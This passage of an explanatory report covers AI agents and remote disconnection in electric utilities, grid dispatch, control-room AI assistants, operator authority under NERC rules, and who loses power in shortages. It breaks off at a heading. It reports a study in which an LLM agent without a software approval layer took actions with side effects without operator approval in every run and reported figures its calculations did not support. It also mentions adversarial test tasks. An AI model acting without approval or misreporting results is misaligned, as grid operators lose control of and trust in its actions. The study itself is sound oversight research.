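# AI Agents in Utility Operations and the Limits on Cutting Off Chosen Customers

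## What can a utility cut off, and how?

An electric utility may cut off a customer's power under rules that differ from place to place. This used to require sending a worker to the building. In much of the United States, a utility can now do it by sending a message to the meter, and ordinary software already handles most of the steps before and after. An AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions through other systems, could do the rest, including choosing whom to cut off. The harm from a mistake would depend on the kind of cutoff, how many people it reaches and how much time anyone has to notice.

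### From the power plant to the meter

Power plants feed high-voltage transmission lines, which carry electricity over long distances to substations. Transformers there lower the voltage, and smaller distribution lines, or feeders, carry the power along streets to each customer's meter. Supply has to match use at every moment. In many parts of North America, a grid operator keeps the two in balance through dispatch, which means deciding, minute by minute, which power plants and other resources run and at what level. The operator usually owns no plants or lines. An executive of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States from Minnesota to Louisiana, compared the job to air traffic control, as Axios reported in *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025).

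Two groups inside a utility can cut off customers, and they work with different information. Control-room operators watch voltages and power flows around the clock and open or close circuit breakers. Their information is about megawatts and lines, and they can learn little from a breaker about the people it serves. The billing office works with customer accounts, which include names, balances, payment plans and notes about health. Its main tool is the customer information system, the database that produces the bills. That system can send a command to a single meter without going through a control-room operator.

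### Four kinds of cut

| Kind of cut | Reason | People affected | Usual speed | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection: ending supply to one account until the utility restores it | Usually an unpaid bill | One account per order, though a utility may send many orders in a day | Notices come first; a remote switch then opens within seconds or minutes | The utility's billing office |
| Direct load control: the utility or its contractor adjusts a customer's equipment, such as an air conditioner or a battery | High demand or high prices | Customers who have signed up, often thousands at once | Minutes to start; typically a few hours in all | The utility or its contractor, sometimes at the grid operator's request |
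| Load shedding: deliberate cuts to some areas or customers | To keep the whole grid from failing | Anything from a neighbourhood to a region | Minutes, often with no warning | The grid operator sets the amount; local utilities make the cuts |
| Safety shutoff: switching off lines to prevent harm | Above all, the risk that a line starts a wildfire in high wind | Everyone on the lines in the danger area | Planned from weather forecasts, often a day or more ahead; power returns after crews inspect the lines | The utility that runs the lines |

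Utilities routinely disconnect customers who don't pay. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a federal statistics agency, counted 13.4 million electricity disconnections for non-payment in 2024 in its *2024 Residential Utility Disconnections Report* (2026). The country had 143.0 million residential electricity customers. Some households lost power more than once, so fewer than 13.4 million homes were affected. Gas companies made 1.7 million disconnections for non-payment among 74.0 million customers.

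Direct load control is the mildest of the four because the customer has agreed to it. It is a form of demand response, in which customers use less at peak times for payment or under an agreement. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025) reports that 10.6 million US customers were enrolled in incentive programmes in 2023, including schemes where customers do the switching themselves. The terms can be specific. Under a pilot in Arizona, the utility may draw on a customer's home battery up to 60 times a year, for one to four hours between 4 and 10 p.m., and pays $110 a year per kilowatt.

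Enough demand response can spare other people a blackout. When a substation near Baltimore failed on 11 August 2025, the grid operator PJM called on demand response and lowered the voltage. By PJM's own estimate, which FERC repeats, these steps reduced the load shedding from a possible 1,200 megawatts to 20 megawatts for 28 minutes.

Load shedding is much blunter, as an event around New Orleans on 25 May 2025 shows. At about 4 p.m. MISO's engineers found that losing one more transmission line could set off cascading outages. Reliability rules gave them 30 minutes to remove the danger, as MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025) explains. At 4:20 MISO told the utility Entergy to cut 500 megawatts. Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) records that staff in the distribution control room started at 4:33 by switching off individual feeders, which allows some choice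 about who loses power. Their load-shedding tool did not contain 500 megawatts of feeders, and by 4:39 they had cut 75. The transmission control room told them to stop and began opening breakers on the high-voltage system, each of which cuts off a far larger block of customers. By 4:53 the overload had fallen below MISO's emergency threshold.

About 100,000 customers lost power without warning, according to Axios. Entergy restored power to the last of its customers at 10:41 that night. Its staff had a more selective method of cutting power but abandoned it because it was too slow. Entergy blames the short deadline and a vague instruction from MISO, among other things. Both explanations seem fair, but Entergy would have faced a trade-off between speed and selectivity anyway.

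In such an emergency, the grid operator decides how much load to cut, and perhaps in which area, but leaves the choice of customers to others. ERCOT (2025), which runs most of the Texas grid, authorises its system operators to order load shedding before power flows pass a stability limit. During the Texas blackouts of February 2021, an ERCOT official explained in Power Magazine that if the system must drop 1,000 megawatts, a transmission company with 20% of the load has to cut 200 of them on its own lines. How precisely the company can choose customers depends on its equipment. The Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), which oversees reliability in the north-central part of the continent, notes that many of its members have to shed load at or near transmission level, while some can do so on the distribution system. Both groups must take account of critical loads in their plans.

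In a safety shutoff, a utility cuts power to customers along a line that could spark a fire if wind brought it down, because it judges the outage less dangerous than the risk of fire. The decision doesn't depend on a power shortage or on unpaid bills.

### One disconnection, step by step

*Remote Connect/Disconnect* (Green and Simmins, 2010) describes, message by message, the technical part of cutting off a customer, such as a household that is two months behind on its electricity bill.

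1. **Overdue bill.** The billing system compares due dates with payments and sends reminders, then a final notice. This is software's work already. Most notices lead no further: EIA counted 94.9 million final notices to electricity customers in 2024, about seven for every disconnection.

2. **Check of the account.** Somebody in the billing office looks for a reason to hold off. The customer may have a payment plan or a dispute over the bill, or may be a protected customer, someone the rules shield from a cut, such as a person who depends on medical equipment at home. Software could replace a person here, and at some utilities a program that looks for flags on the account may already do so.

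3. **Work order.** In the design that Oracle, a supplier of billing software, sets out in *Supported Service Order Processes*, a request to stop service at an older meter creates a job for a field worker. The same request at a smart meter creates a command. Green and Simmins have a customer service representative start the command. Software could replace that person too.

4. **Meter-control software.** The command goes to a central program, the "head-end", which sends it out over the utility's meter network. A well-secured system also signs the command, attaching a code that lets the meter reject orders from anyone else. The 2010 sequence has no signing step.

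5. **Open switch.** A communications card in the meter passes the command to the metering board, which trips a relay. This relay is the remote disconnect switch: a switch inside a smart meter that opens or closes a customer's supply on command. No person acts at this step.

6. **Confirmation.** The meter reports back along the same path, to the billing system and to a database of meter events. Commands do fail. At Middle Tennessee Electric, a cooperative with 220,000 meters, 96 of roughly 2,010 disconnect commands failed in an average month, according to T&D World's *Remote Disconnections*. The system then emails staff, who sort out nearly all the failures from the office. Software could replace them as well, by retrying until the switch opens.

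7. **Reconnection.** The customer pays. In Green and Simmins' version a representative starts the reconnection and the messages run as before, ending with a closed relay. Middle Tennessee Electric has already taken the person out: a payment that covers the overdue amount triggers reconnection at any hour, where customers used to wait an hour or two for a crew.

Steps 4 to 6 carry out an order without checking the reasons for it, so a mistaken order goes through just as a correct one does. Any doubt about the customer has to come up at step 2 or 3.

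In an example from a manual by the software company SAP, an agent restores a customer's electricity remotely and immediately but has to send a technician to restore the gas. The usual reason for such a visit is safety, since somebody has to check that no appliance in the house is open and leaking when the gas comes back on.

### A rule, a score and an agent

Suppose the household owes $240 and the bill is 45 days overdue. Three quite different sorts of software might deal with it.

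A fixed rule is a condition written in advance. For example, a rule might create a disconnection order if the balance is above $150, the final notice is more than 10 days old and the account carries no medical flag. The rule gives the same result every time, and anyone can read it to see why a household met it, but it can't account for anything its author left out. Utilities have long used such rules in equipment as well as in billing. Automatic reclosers on power lines, for instance, cut the current when they sense a fault and restore it if the fault clears.

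A machine-learning score is an estimate. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) uses the US Department of Energy's description of machine learning: computers detect patterns in massive datasets and make predictions from them. Trained on past accounts, a model might give a household a 78% chance of not paying within a month. Nobody wrote down the reasons for that number, and they may be hard to recover. The score leads to a cutoff only if a person acts on it or a rule applies to it, such as one that sends every account above 75% to the front of the queue.

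An AI agent gets a goal and some tools. Told to reduce overdue balances this month, it might read an account's history, find that the customer always pays late but does pay, and text the customer an offer of a payment plan. If the customer doesn't reply and the utility has connected the agent to its meter-control software, the agent might also send the disconnect command. Nobody fixes these steps beforehand, so the agent could act differently with another household, or with the same one on another day. It might use a rule or a score along the way. What it can do to the customer depends mostly on which systems it can reach, and only partly on the model's ability.

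Utilities already use some AI in customer service. Ofgem's *Understanding AI in the energy sector*, a post by the British energy regulator and the Energy Ombudsman, describes chatbots that handle enquiries and complaints, and AI that may help produce bills or identify customers who need extra help. Ofgem expects companies to make it easy to reach a human. Generative AI is still new to most utility operations. *SB 1011* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, found that the vast majority of the automated systems utilities use are not generative AI.

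The same analysis shows the risk of a loose definition. The bill would regulate any "automated decision system", meaning a computational process whose output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. The committee's staff concluded that the bill's limits would apply to ordinary reclosers, which might then need human approval for every operation. California's existing definition of an AI model is broad in another way, because it covers machine-based systems that infer outputs from inputs with varying levels of autonomy. Both a system that produces payment scores and an agent with access to the meters could qualify.

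Stewart and colleagues would sort uses by consequence instead. They suggest that high-consequence actions, such as autonomous grid protection, may need fallbacks and manual controls, while customer energy reports can tolerate more automation. A remote disconnection is hard to place on that scale because cutting off one house barely affects the grid, but for someone inside who is on a ventilator, it may be as serious as anything a control room does.

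### Targeted service denial

Targeted service denial means cutting or reducing service to chosen customers while others keep theirs, whatever the reason and whether or not the cut is lawful or fair. Disconnection for non-payment is the plainest example. Direct load control also counts because it reduces service to particular customers, even though they have agreed to it. Load shedding and safety shutoffs count when somebody chooses which lines to cut, even without seeing the names of the customers on them. An outage caused by a storm bringing down a feeder does not count because nobody chose which customers would lose service.

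Utilities could always cut off chosen customers, but each method had a built-in limit. Sending a worker was precise but slow. Before it had remote switches, Middle Tennessee Electric needed about 2,900 truck trips a month to connect and disconnect meters, and collections always ran behind because the number of crews was limited. The worker also stood at the door, where a customer could show a receipt or an oxygen machine. T&D World lists the end of confrontations at the door among the benefits of the new system. That surely benefits the crews, but it also removes the last person likely to see who is inside. Cutting power to a whole street was fast, but it also affected the neighbours and perhaps a clinic, so it was useless for pressing one household to pay and very hard to do quietly.

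A switch in the meter can cut off a single house, as a worker can, and is faster than a street-wide cut. It can also be used on many houses at once. At 10 a.m., for example, Middle Tennessee Electric simultaneously disconnects all customers who are moving out. In 2010, Green and Simmins listed "emergency load control" among the switch's uses, along with non-payment and moving out, so a utility with enough switches could in principle shed load house by house and leave the rest of the street on.

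The number of advanced meters in the United States grew from 6.7 million in 2007 to 128.4 million at the end of 2023, or 76.8% of all meters, according to FERC. The share is 90.1% in the region that includes Texas and 25.4% in New England. These figures count meters that record use at least hourly and report it at least daily, and not all of them contain a switch. Middle Tennessee Electric planned switches for 90% of its meters. Meters with a switch cost more, and the difference can add up to millions of dollars across a utility.

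After the change, the cooperative's truck trips fell from 2,900 a month to about four. The limit on large batches of disconnections there is now the call centre. A mass disconnection can overwhelm it, so managers have to match the pace to the number of people available to answer the phone.

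## What do AI systems do in grid control rooms, and who is in charge?

Control-room operators seldom deal with individual customers, but their decisions determine whether anyone has to lose power in a shortage. The control room is the only part of a utility where North American reliability rules require a qualified person at the desk. AI tools have reached several control rooms. Nearly all of the tools that grid operators and researchers have publicly described give advice to a person, who decides what to do with it. How much that advice could affect a power cut depends on where it enters the dispatch calculation.

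### Dispatch as an optimisation

Every few minutes a grid operator's software looks for the cheapest way to run the available power plants without breaking the grid's physical limits. Call the output of plant *i* pᵢ (in megawatts), its cost per megawatt-hour cᵢ, and the demand at point *n* of the network dₙ. In its simplest form, which ignores losses on the lines, the problem is to choose the outputs that

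- minimise Σ cᵢpᵢ, the total cost per hour,
- while Σ pᵢ = Σ dₙ, so that supply equals demand,
- every pᵢ stays between that plant's minimum and maximum,
- and −Fₗ ≤ fₗ ≤ Fₗ for every line *l*, where fₗ is the flow on the line and Fₗ the most it can carry.

The operator can't choose the flows directly, because power spreads over every path between plant and customer in proportions fixed by physics. The flow on line *l* is fₗ = Σ Hₗₙ(gₙ − dₙ), summed over all points *n*. Here gₙ is the generation at point *n*, and Hₗₙ is the fraction of a megawatt sent from *n* to a fixed reference point that travels over line *l*.

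Suppose a city uses 400 megawatts. Plant A can supply 500 megawatts at $20 a megawatt-hour, but the line from it to the city carries at most 300. Plant B is in the city and can supply 150 megawatts at $60 a megawatt-hour. Without the line limit, plant A would supply everything for $8,000 an hour. Because of the limit, A supplies 300 megawatts and B the other 100, which raises the cost to $12,000 an hour.

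If demand rises to 480 megawatts, the problem has no solution, because the two plants can deliver only 450 between them. The usual remedy is to add a quantity sₙ for unserved demand at each point, so that Σ pᵢ + Σ sₙ = Σ dₙ, and to price it at thousands of dollars a megawatt-hour. The software then leaves people without power only when there is no other option. Here it would report a shortfall of 30 megawatts in the city, but not which customers should lose power. A person or another program still has to choose the streets.

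The limits must also hold after the loss of any one line or plant, a rule called the N-1 criterion. For each line that might fail, the flow on every other line has to stay within its limit. With 10,000 lines, that makes nearly 100 million conditions, and the software has to find the few that matter. A check of this general kind led MISO to order the power cuts around New Orleans in May 2025.

A day ahead, the operator also decides which plants to start, since many need hours to warm up. This is called the unit commitment problem. Each plant is either on or off in each hour, so a hundred plants allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations for a single hour. Solvers rule out huge blocks of combinations at once, but can still take a long time. The targets then go to the plants electronically. Ordinary software has therefore made many of the decisions in control rooms for years, with operators monitoring it and stepping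 in.

### Where machine learning comes in

The demand figures in the equations are forecasts. Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, showed what goes into a forecast by training four simple models on ERCOT's load data for 2023 and 2024. Dziho works for the Texas Reliability Entity, which oversees compliance with reliability standards in the ERCOT region. The error averaged 480 megawatts, against peaks of 70,000 to 85,000. That is under 1% of the peak but close to the 500 megawatts that MISO told Entergy to cut. Grid operators keep plants in reserve to absorb errors of this size. The model was a teaching example and didn't use weather data, as ERCOT's own forecasts do.

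The optimiser treats the forecast as correct. If the forecast is 2,000 megawatts too low on a freezing evening, the software may start too few plants, and nothing later in the calculation would reveal the mistake before demand exceeded the forecast. A forecasting model therefore has more influence than the word "advice" suggests, even where operators can override it.

Machine learning can also change the limits on power lines. A line can carry more when cold wind cools it. A utility that estimates the limit from current conditions, a practice called dynamic line rating, may avoid both expensive generation and unnecessary cuts. Portland General Electric has run a demonstration, which Dziho lists among real operational uses. If the estimate were too high, the software would overload a line it had rated as safe.

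*View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes a competition in unit commitment that ran until March 2026 on realistic scenarios from the Irish power system. EPRI, which works with utilities, wanted to learn whether AI could make these calculations faster and keep them accurate. This seems one of the safer uses, because checking a proposed schedule against the limits is far easier than finding one, and a conventional program can do the checking.

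Sorting alarms is harder to check, because no second program can determine for certain which ones matter. According to Kroposki in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a disturbance can set off a thousand alarms in an hour. A classifier's misses are also easy to overlook. In another of Dziho's examples, a model that labelled points on a distribution network as normal or at risk of voltage trouble got 84% of them right but missed 5 of the 21 that were at risk.

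### What is running, and what it may do

The clearest case of AI agents in daily use is at the California ISO (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid. CAISO is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, the body with the widest view of a region's grid and the highest authority over it. Owners of plants and lines ask before they take equipment out for maintenance. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a panel at a 2026 engineering conference. Reviewing one day's outages takes about 40 hours of analysts' time.

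The system that OATI, a software company, built with CAISO divides the work among several agents. Each night, one goes through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, compares them with past outages and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures, with citations, and another monitors critical outages and raises an alert when conditions change. OATI also lists "autonomous agents", but "autonomous" here means only that an event can start them without anyone asking. In Khuhro's description, none of the agents approves an outage or opens a breaker, and reviewers have the final say.

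Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, and the account gives the time saved but no error rate. It would help to know how often the nightly report misses a request that an analyst would have questioned. When the audience asked how to test for missed events, the panel suggested benchmarking, with human reviewers as a second line of defence. Human review depends on people continuing to check work that is nearly always right.

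The other systems discussed on the panel were further from production. Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) described agents that would follow the steps a human operator takes: look for overloads, identify ways to move power, then recheck the grid with the recommended action in place. These agents use conventional solvers for the calculations. Anderson said that language models, the kind of AI that produces text, invent data categories and sometimes ignore an instruction and return a query in the wrong language. PNNL's remedy is a shared, standard vocabulary for grid data and strict control over how fresh the data are, since an agent working from stale measurements may recommend something dangerous.

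EPRI's alarm assistant, aLLarMa, lets an operator ask questions about alarms in plain English. Its 2026 version adds what EPRI calls "basic suggested actions". EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims that this design eliminates hallucinations, meaning plausible but false output. Even if that is true, it applies only to what the system reports about the data, because a suggested action can be wrong when every figure in it is correct.

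EPRI's other assistant, Raphson, creates a group of agents to carry out planning studies. An engineer approves the scope, and the agents then run simulations, fix simple errors in the grid model and write the report. They may loop for many rounds, but they work on files and simulations, not the live grid.

Two US national laboratories have built assistants for grid operators. At Argonne, Jin and Kim (2025) built GridMind, which connects language-model agents to conventional solvers. One agent handles scheduling, and another can take a weather forecast, simulate a hurricane and look for equipment that might fail. In tests on standard model grids, Jin and Kim found that the system gave correct solutions with every language model they tried. In Argonne's public article *GridMind*, Kim explains that all the numbers come from tested tools and that the system "doesn't replace operators". GridMind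 advises operators and is still a research system.

The other assistant, eGridGPT, comes from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Kroposki starts from a model of how experts decide under pressure, in which an operator notices an alarm, recalls a similar case, runs a study and then gives instructions or acts. The laboratory's alarm tool proposes the next step and waits for a yes or a no. In one example, it offers to restart a data link, then to re-run a power flow study, then to redispatch generation. The three prompts look alike on the screen, so an operator who has just typed "yes" twice would need to notice that the third step changes the output of real power plants, while re-running a study changes nothing outside the computer.

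The laboratory plans more automation than its prompts describe. Kroposki names a fully automated digital twin, a computer model that mirrors the live grid, as the next step, and wants more automation "especially in emergency condition". Operators have the least time in emergencies and would gain the most from help then, but emergencies are rare, so a model's training data will include few of them. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026), who leads the engineering of eGridGPT, lists extreme cases outside the training data among the hurdles.

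Utilities use much of their AI for inspection. Dziho reports that Baltimore Gas and Electric flies drones along transmission lines and uses image recognition to find defects, and that National Grid monitors the vegetation around its lines with satellite data. A mistake in this work means a missed defect or a wasted crew visit. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning in real-time operations as decision support that gives people recommendations. Another grid operator, PJM (2024), wrote after its own trials that the potential was enormous but would take time to realize.

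### How well agents do on grid tasks

Researchers have gone much further in simulation, where an agent can act without endangering anybody. Some use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise its score. The main test for these agents is Learning to Run a Power Network, a family of simulated grids on which an agent has to keep power flowing. Each line in a substation can connect to one of two bars, and the agent works mainly by switching lines from one bar to the other, which sends power along different routes. This can relieve an overloaded line without changing a power plant's output or cutting off a customer.

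The difficulty is the number of choices. A substation with ten connections has 2⁹, or 512, possible arrangements, and a grid has many substations. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes the measure that matters most, the ratio of a line's flow to its limit. When the ratio is close to one, the line is near overheating, and if it stays overloaded it may disconnect and shift its power onto neighbouring lines. The same paper treats auditing as a separate problem, because operators must be able to check the program's recommendations even when it scores well.

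Researchers judge these programs partly on survival, meaning how long the simulated grid keeps running. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports results for all twelve months of a simulated year. Without any intervention, the grid often failed within the day, sometimes after a few hours. With the program in control, it lasted nearly the full 24 hours in every month, with a few exceptions, and lines overloaded much less. But a grid that nobody operates is easy to beat. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) makes a harder comparison on a 118-point grid, testing its program against an adapted version of the one that won a 2023 competition. It also measures how long each decision takes. Neither paper shows how the programs would compare with a trained crew.

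Tests of language-model agents look more like office work, and success rates vary a good deal with the task. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), agents study a grid, find the most dangerous failures and propose remedies, while a hidden evaluator recomputes the physics. Good and bad agents differed in more than their ability to spot the worst failure. For example, some agents wasted their limited checks on duplicates.

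*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on the narrower and harder problem of fixing grid simulations that fail to solve. The linear equations for line flows are an approximation. The full equations include voltages and are nonlinear, and sometimes the solver finds no answer. One cause is a lack of the voltage support that keeps a real grid from collapsing. Engineers then inspect the case, try a change and run it again. The paper gave this job to seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with 46 broken cases on each of two model grids. An agent could make up to ten changes, each time slightly adjusting a generator's voltage, switching a voltage-support device or moving a transformer setting by one step. It succeeded if the equations then had a solution that kept generators within their limits and every customer connected.

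Agents that could see the result of each step generally did better than chatbots that had to name all their actions in advance. Teams of agents cost more than single agents and were not consistently better. The failures included invalid actions, timeouts and unsolved cases. Mansutti and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the results partly reflect luck, and they left voltage limits out of the definition of success. They also barred the agents from reducing demand. Cutting off customers can be the quickest way to rescue a grid that is short of voltage support, so the benchmark can't be used to test whether an agent would do this too early.

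Another agent had more trouble. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reports on GridDebugAgent, which tries to repair grid cases that break operating limits. It fully repaired 17 of 39. Across all the cases it cut the number of violations from 497 to 237, as counted by a simulator after the agent had finished, so a false claim of success earned nothing. The results got worse as the grid grew:

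| Points in the model grid | Fully repaired | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 61.5% | 84.6% |
| 30 | 46.2% | 69.2% |
| 57 | 23.1% | 53.8% |

The agent ran out of its allotted steps on the larger grids. The step limit might be the reason, and newer models may well do better. Still, a real transmission grid has thousands of points, and EPRI wants Raphson to handle models with 150,000. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate project from Argonne's, did better on the more routine job of assessing how a new connection would affect the grid. It passed 49 of 56 test scenarios, though these came from a loop in which the system corrects itself, which probably inflates the score.

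In the test most relevant to agents with access to switches, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos connected a language model to a digital twin of the Greek transmission network (*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, 2026). They put a layer of ordinary software with four rules between the model and its tools. The agent may use only listed tools, may take only a set number of steps, and needs an operator's approval for any action with side effects. Every number the operator sees must come from the underlying calculations.

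On 118 tasks, some of them deliberate attempts to mislead the agent, the main model succeeded in 93.7% of 590 runs. The four rules held in all of a further 1,416 runs with four different models, so the true rate of violations on such tasks is probably below about 0.2%. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer, the same model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that called for it, and the calculations supported the numbers in only 39.2% of its answers. The safety therefore came entirely from the software around the model, though the model wasn't necessarily reckless, since nothing else was there to ask an operator for approval. Mylonas and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier grid assistants, including GridMind and eGridGPT, and found no description of a mandatory human approval step in any of them, though some may have one.

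### Who may give an order

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for North America's bulk electric system, roughly the grid at 100 kilovolts and above. These standards become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Four of them create most of what amounts to operator authority, the power and duty of a named, qualified person to order or refuse actions on the grid.

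TOP-001 requires a transmission operator, a company that runs high-voltage lines, to keep its area reliable by acting itself or by giving Operating Instructions to others. IRO-001 gives the reliability coordinator the same duty for a wider region. Recipients must carry out these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements, and must report back if they can't. PER-003 requires these organisations to staff their real-time desks with people with a valid NERC certificate. EOP-011 requires plans for emergencies, including load shedding that operators control and can carry out in time. FERC approved its fourth version, EOP-011-4, in February 2024.

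In 2015, FERC approved NERC's definition of an Operating Instruction (FERC, 2015). Under it, the "operating personnel" who run the bulk grid in real time give such an instruction when they order somebody to change some part of the grid or to keep it as it is. The definition excludes discussion of options. An assistant that lists three ways to relieve an overload is therefore not issuing an instruction. The operator issues one by choosing an option and ordering it.

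Software probably could not issue such a command, because the wording requires it to come from personnel. NERC's glossary also describes a system operator as an individual at a control center. Choi raised this difficulty on a slide with the question "Does AI follow NERC certification?" NERC certifies people who pass an exam and has no certificate for software.

Other companies probably don't have to obey a command from software, even when the command is lawful. A power plant that ignored an agent's command would not be refusing an Operating Instruction, because it never received one. An agent that tried to direct other companies would face this problem immediately, unless a certified operator adopted its proposals and gave the orders.

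The rules would more easily allow an agent that worked the utility's own switches. A transmission operator may act directly, and utilities already use relays that cut off blocks of customers automatically when the grid's frequency drops too far. NERC requires certified people at the desk, but it doesn't require one of them to take every action. A utility could argue that an agent with access to its breakers is one more automatic device, and that the operator on duty is responsible for it. But a relay does one thing at a threshold that engineers set beforehand, whereas an agent chooses what to do, and the person responsible can't know the choice in advance. The standards' wording doesn't settle whether the argument holds. Utilities do have a reason to want such an agent. In May 2025 Entergy gave up its more selective way of cutting power because it was too slow, and software that could pick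 500 megawatts of feeders in a minute would have spared many people an outage.

Other definitions also assume that people operate the grid. *Aggregation of Control*, a Texas RE presentation (Georgoulis, 2026), gives the definition of a control center as one or more facilities "hosting operating personnel" who monitor and control the grid. NERC asked FERC in December 2024 to approve a modified definition, and FERC (2026) answered in March. Read literally, the version in the presentation would not cover a site from which software ran the grid alone, so some of the security duties for control centers might not apply there, though presumably nobody intended that gap.

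In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The paper is non-binding guidance and describes these tools as support for operators. In March 2026, Dziho made the same point for Texas RE, calling AI "a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators". Texas RE rates AI as a moderate risk, and Dziho advises having people review AI recommendations and fitting the technology into NERC's existing framework. People who work in that framework disagree about what it allows. Kroposki tells audiences that NERC's security standards currently rule out cloud services, while PNNL, on the CAISO panel, cited demonstrated ways to build compliant control-room applications in the cloud.

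Under any reading, the NERC standards apply only to the bulk grid, which does not include household meters. Disconnecting a house remotely is therefore not an Operating Instruction, and a billing clerk can do it without a NERC certificate. An AI agent doing the clerk's job would not need one either. The requirement for a qualified person covers cuts that black out whole districts, but not the disconnection of a single chosen customer, which is the most precise kind of targeted service denial.

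The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act regulates AI tools themselves, whereas NERC mainly regulates the organisations and control-room staff who use them. The Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, including software that serves as a safety component in running the electricity supply. Mylonas and colleagues cite that duty, along with the practice of leaving switching to certified operators, as the reason for their approval rule. An agent that controls breakers in Greece could therefore be legally required to have human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027.

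## How do algorithms choose whose power to cut in a shortage or high fire risk?

A utility ordered to cut 500 megawatts usually decides which customers lose power by using a list of power lines that its engineers drew up beforehand. Thermostat programmes and wildfire shutoffs rely more on forecasting software. None of these methods needs an AI agent, but each involves a judgement about whose loss of power matters least. An agent that took over the job would probably start from the same lists, forecasts and penalties.

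### Thermostats and the override

In direct load control, customers put themselves on the list by enrolling and accepting the programme's terms. When demand runs high, software estimates what each home could contribute. In simplified form, the expected reduction from home *h* is

rₕ = qₕ(bₕ − eₕ),

where bₕ is the power the home would normally use at that hour, eₕ is what it would use once the software has raised the thermostat, and qₕ is the probability that nobody in the home changes it back. All three are forecasts, which a machine-learning model can make from the weather and past meter readings. Suppose a home would normally use 2.5 kilowatts, would use 1.3 with the thermostat three degrees higher, and has an 85% chance of leaving the setting alone. It counts for 1.02 kilowatts, so a utility that wants 10 megawatts needs about 9,800 homes like it.

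The terms usually cap how far the temperature may move and for how long. Even within those limits, a household with a newborn or a sick relative may need to opt out on the day itself, and the override lets it do so. The override also makes up for the software's inability to detect who is at home.

Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Xcel Energy locked 22,000 Colorado customers out of their thermostats for hours one Tuesday in 2022, when it was over 90 degrees Fahrenheit outside. Some reported 88 degrees indoors. They had joined a programme that paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. Xcel said that an unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning, and that this was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override the settings. Emmett Romine, a vice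 president at Xcel, said that the programme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control. Tony Talarico, whose partner's thermostat locked at 78 or 79, had not known that this could happen.

Romine and Talarico may both be right. People consented to the terms when they enrolled, but that was possibly years earlier, and few of them are likely to have had the terms in mind that afternoon. A lockout sets qₕ to 1 in the formula, so the utility gets its most reliable reduction on the day when the household has most reason to want the override. Three years later, in August, Xcel Energy (2025) asked Coloradans to save electricity voluntarily from 3 to 10 p.m. and suggested setting thermostats to 78 or higher. Such an appeal lets each household decide, but the utility can't be sure how much demand will fall.

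Software that ranks homes by expected reduction will tend to pick those with a heavy air-conditioning load, some of them badly insulated, and households that seldom override it, perhaps because they don't know how. If everyone gets the same flat payment, the households it picks most often earn the least per event. *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (2026), which studies home devices that a company runs together as if they were one power plant, treats fairness rules as a way to make up for flat payments. It advises regulators to fit the rule to the local grid and its customers rather than apply one rule to everybody.

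Some newer designs move part of the choice into the home. A 2026 conference paper from ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency organisation, describes "whole-home" demand response, in which the utility sends a single signal and local controls reduce the use of particular devices. The customer's preferences determine which ones, such as the dryer or the air conditioner. The same equipment can cap the home's total demand, so the utility learns less about the household but has more control over its electricity use.

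### Cutting by feeder

When voluntary reductions run out, the utility cuts power feeder by feeder. Its engineers exempt the feeders that serve hospitals, police stations, water plants and similar sites, then rotate the outage through a list of the others, turning each off for a set time.

Rotating outages work only while the cut is small compared with the load that isn't exempt. Suppose half of a utility's load is on exempt feeders. If the utility must shed 10% of its total load, each of the other feeders is off for a fifth of the time, or 12 minutes in every hour. At 25%, each is off half the time. At 50%, they are all off continuously.

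In February 2021, a winter storm disabled power plants in Texas and ERCOT ordered power cuts. About half of the state's feeders were available for rotation, according to Tantalus' *TRUFlex Farmersville Case Study* (2025). Tantalus sells an alternative to feeder cuts, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but other accounts agree on the outcome. *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021) reports that ERCOT's order was so large that many utilities left some neighbourhoods off until the crisis ended.

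When a utility exempts a hospital's feeder from outages, it also protects the houses on that line. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, told Skibell and Lee that these neighbours are "essentially freeloading" and that circuits without critical sites tend to have more low-income residents. If so, a neutral-looking rule to spare hospitals could push outages towards poorer districts even if nobody at the utility had looked at income.

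### Who lost power in Texas

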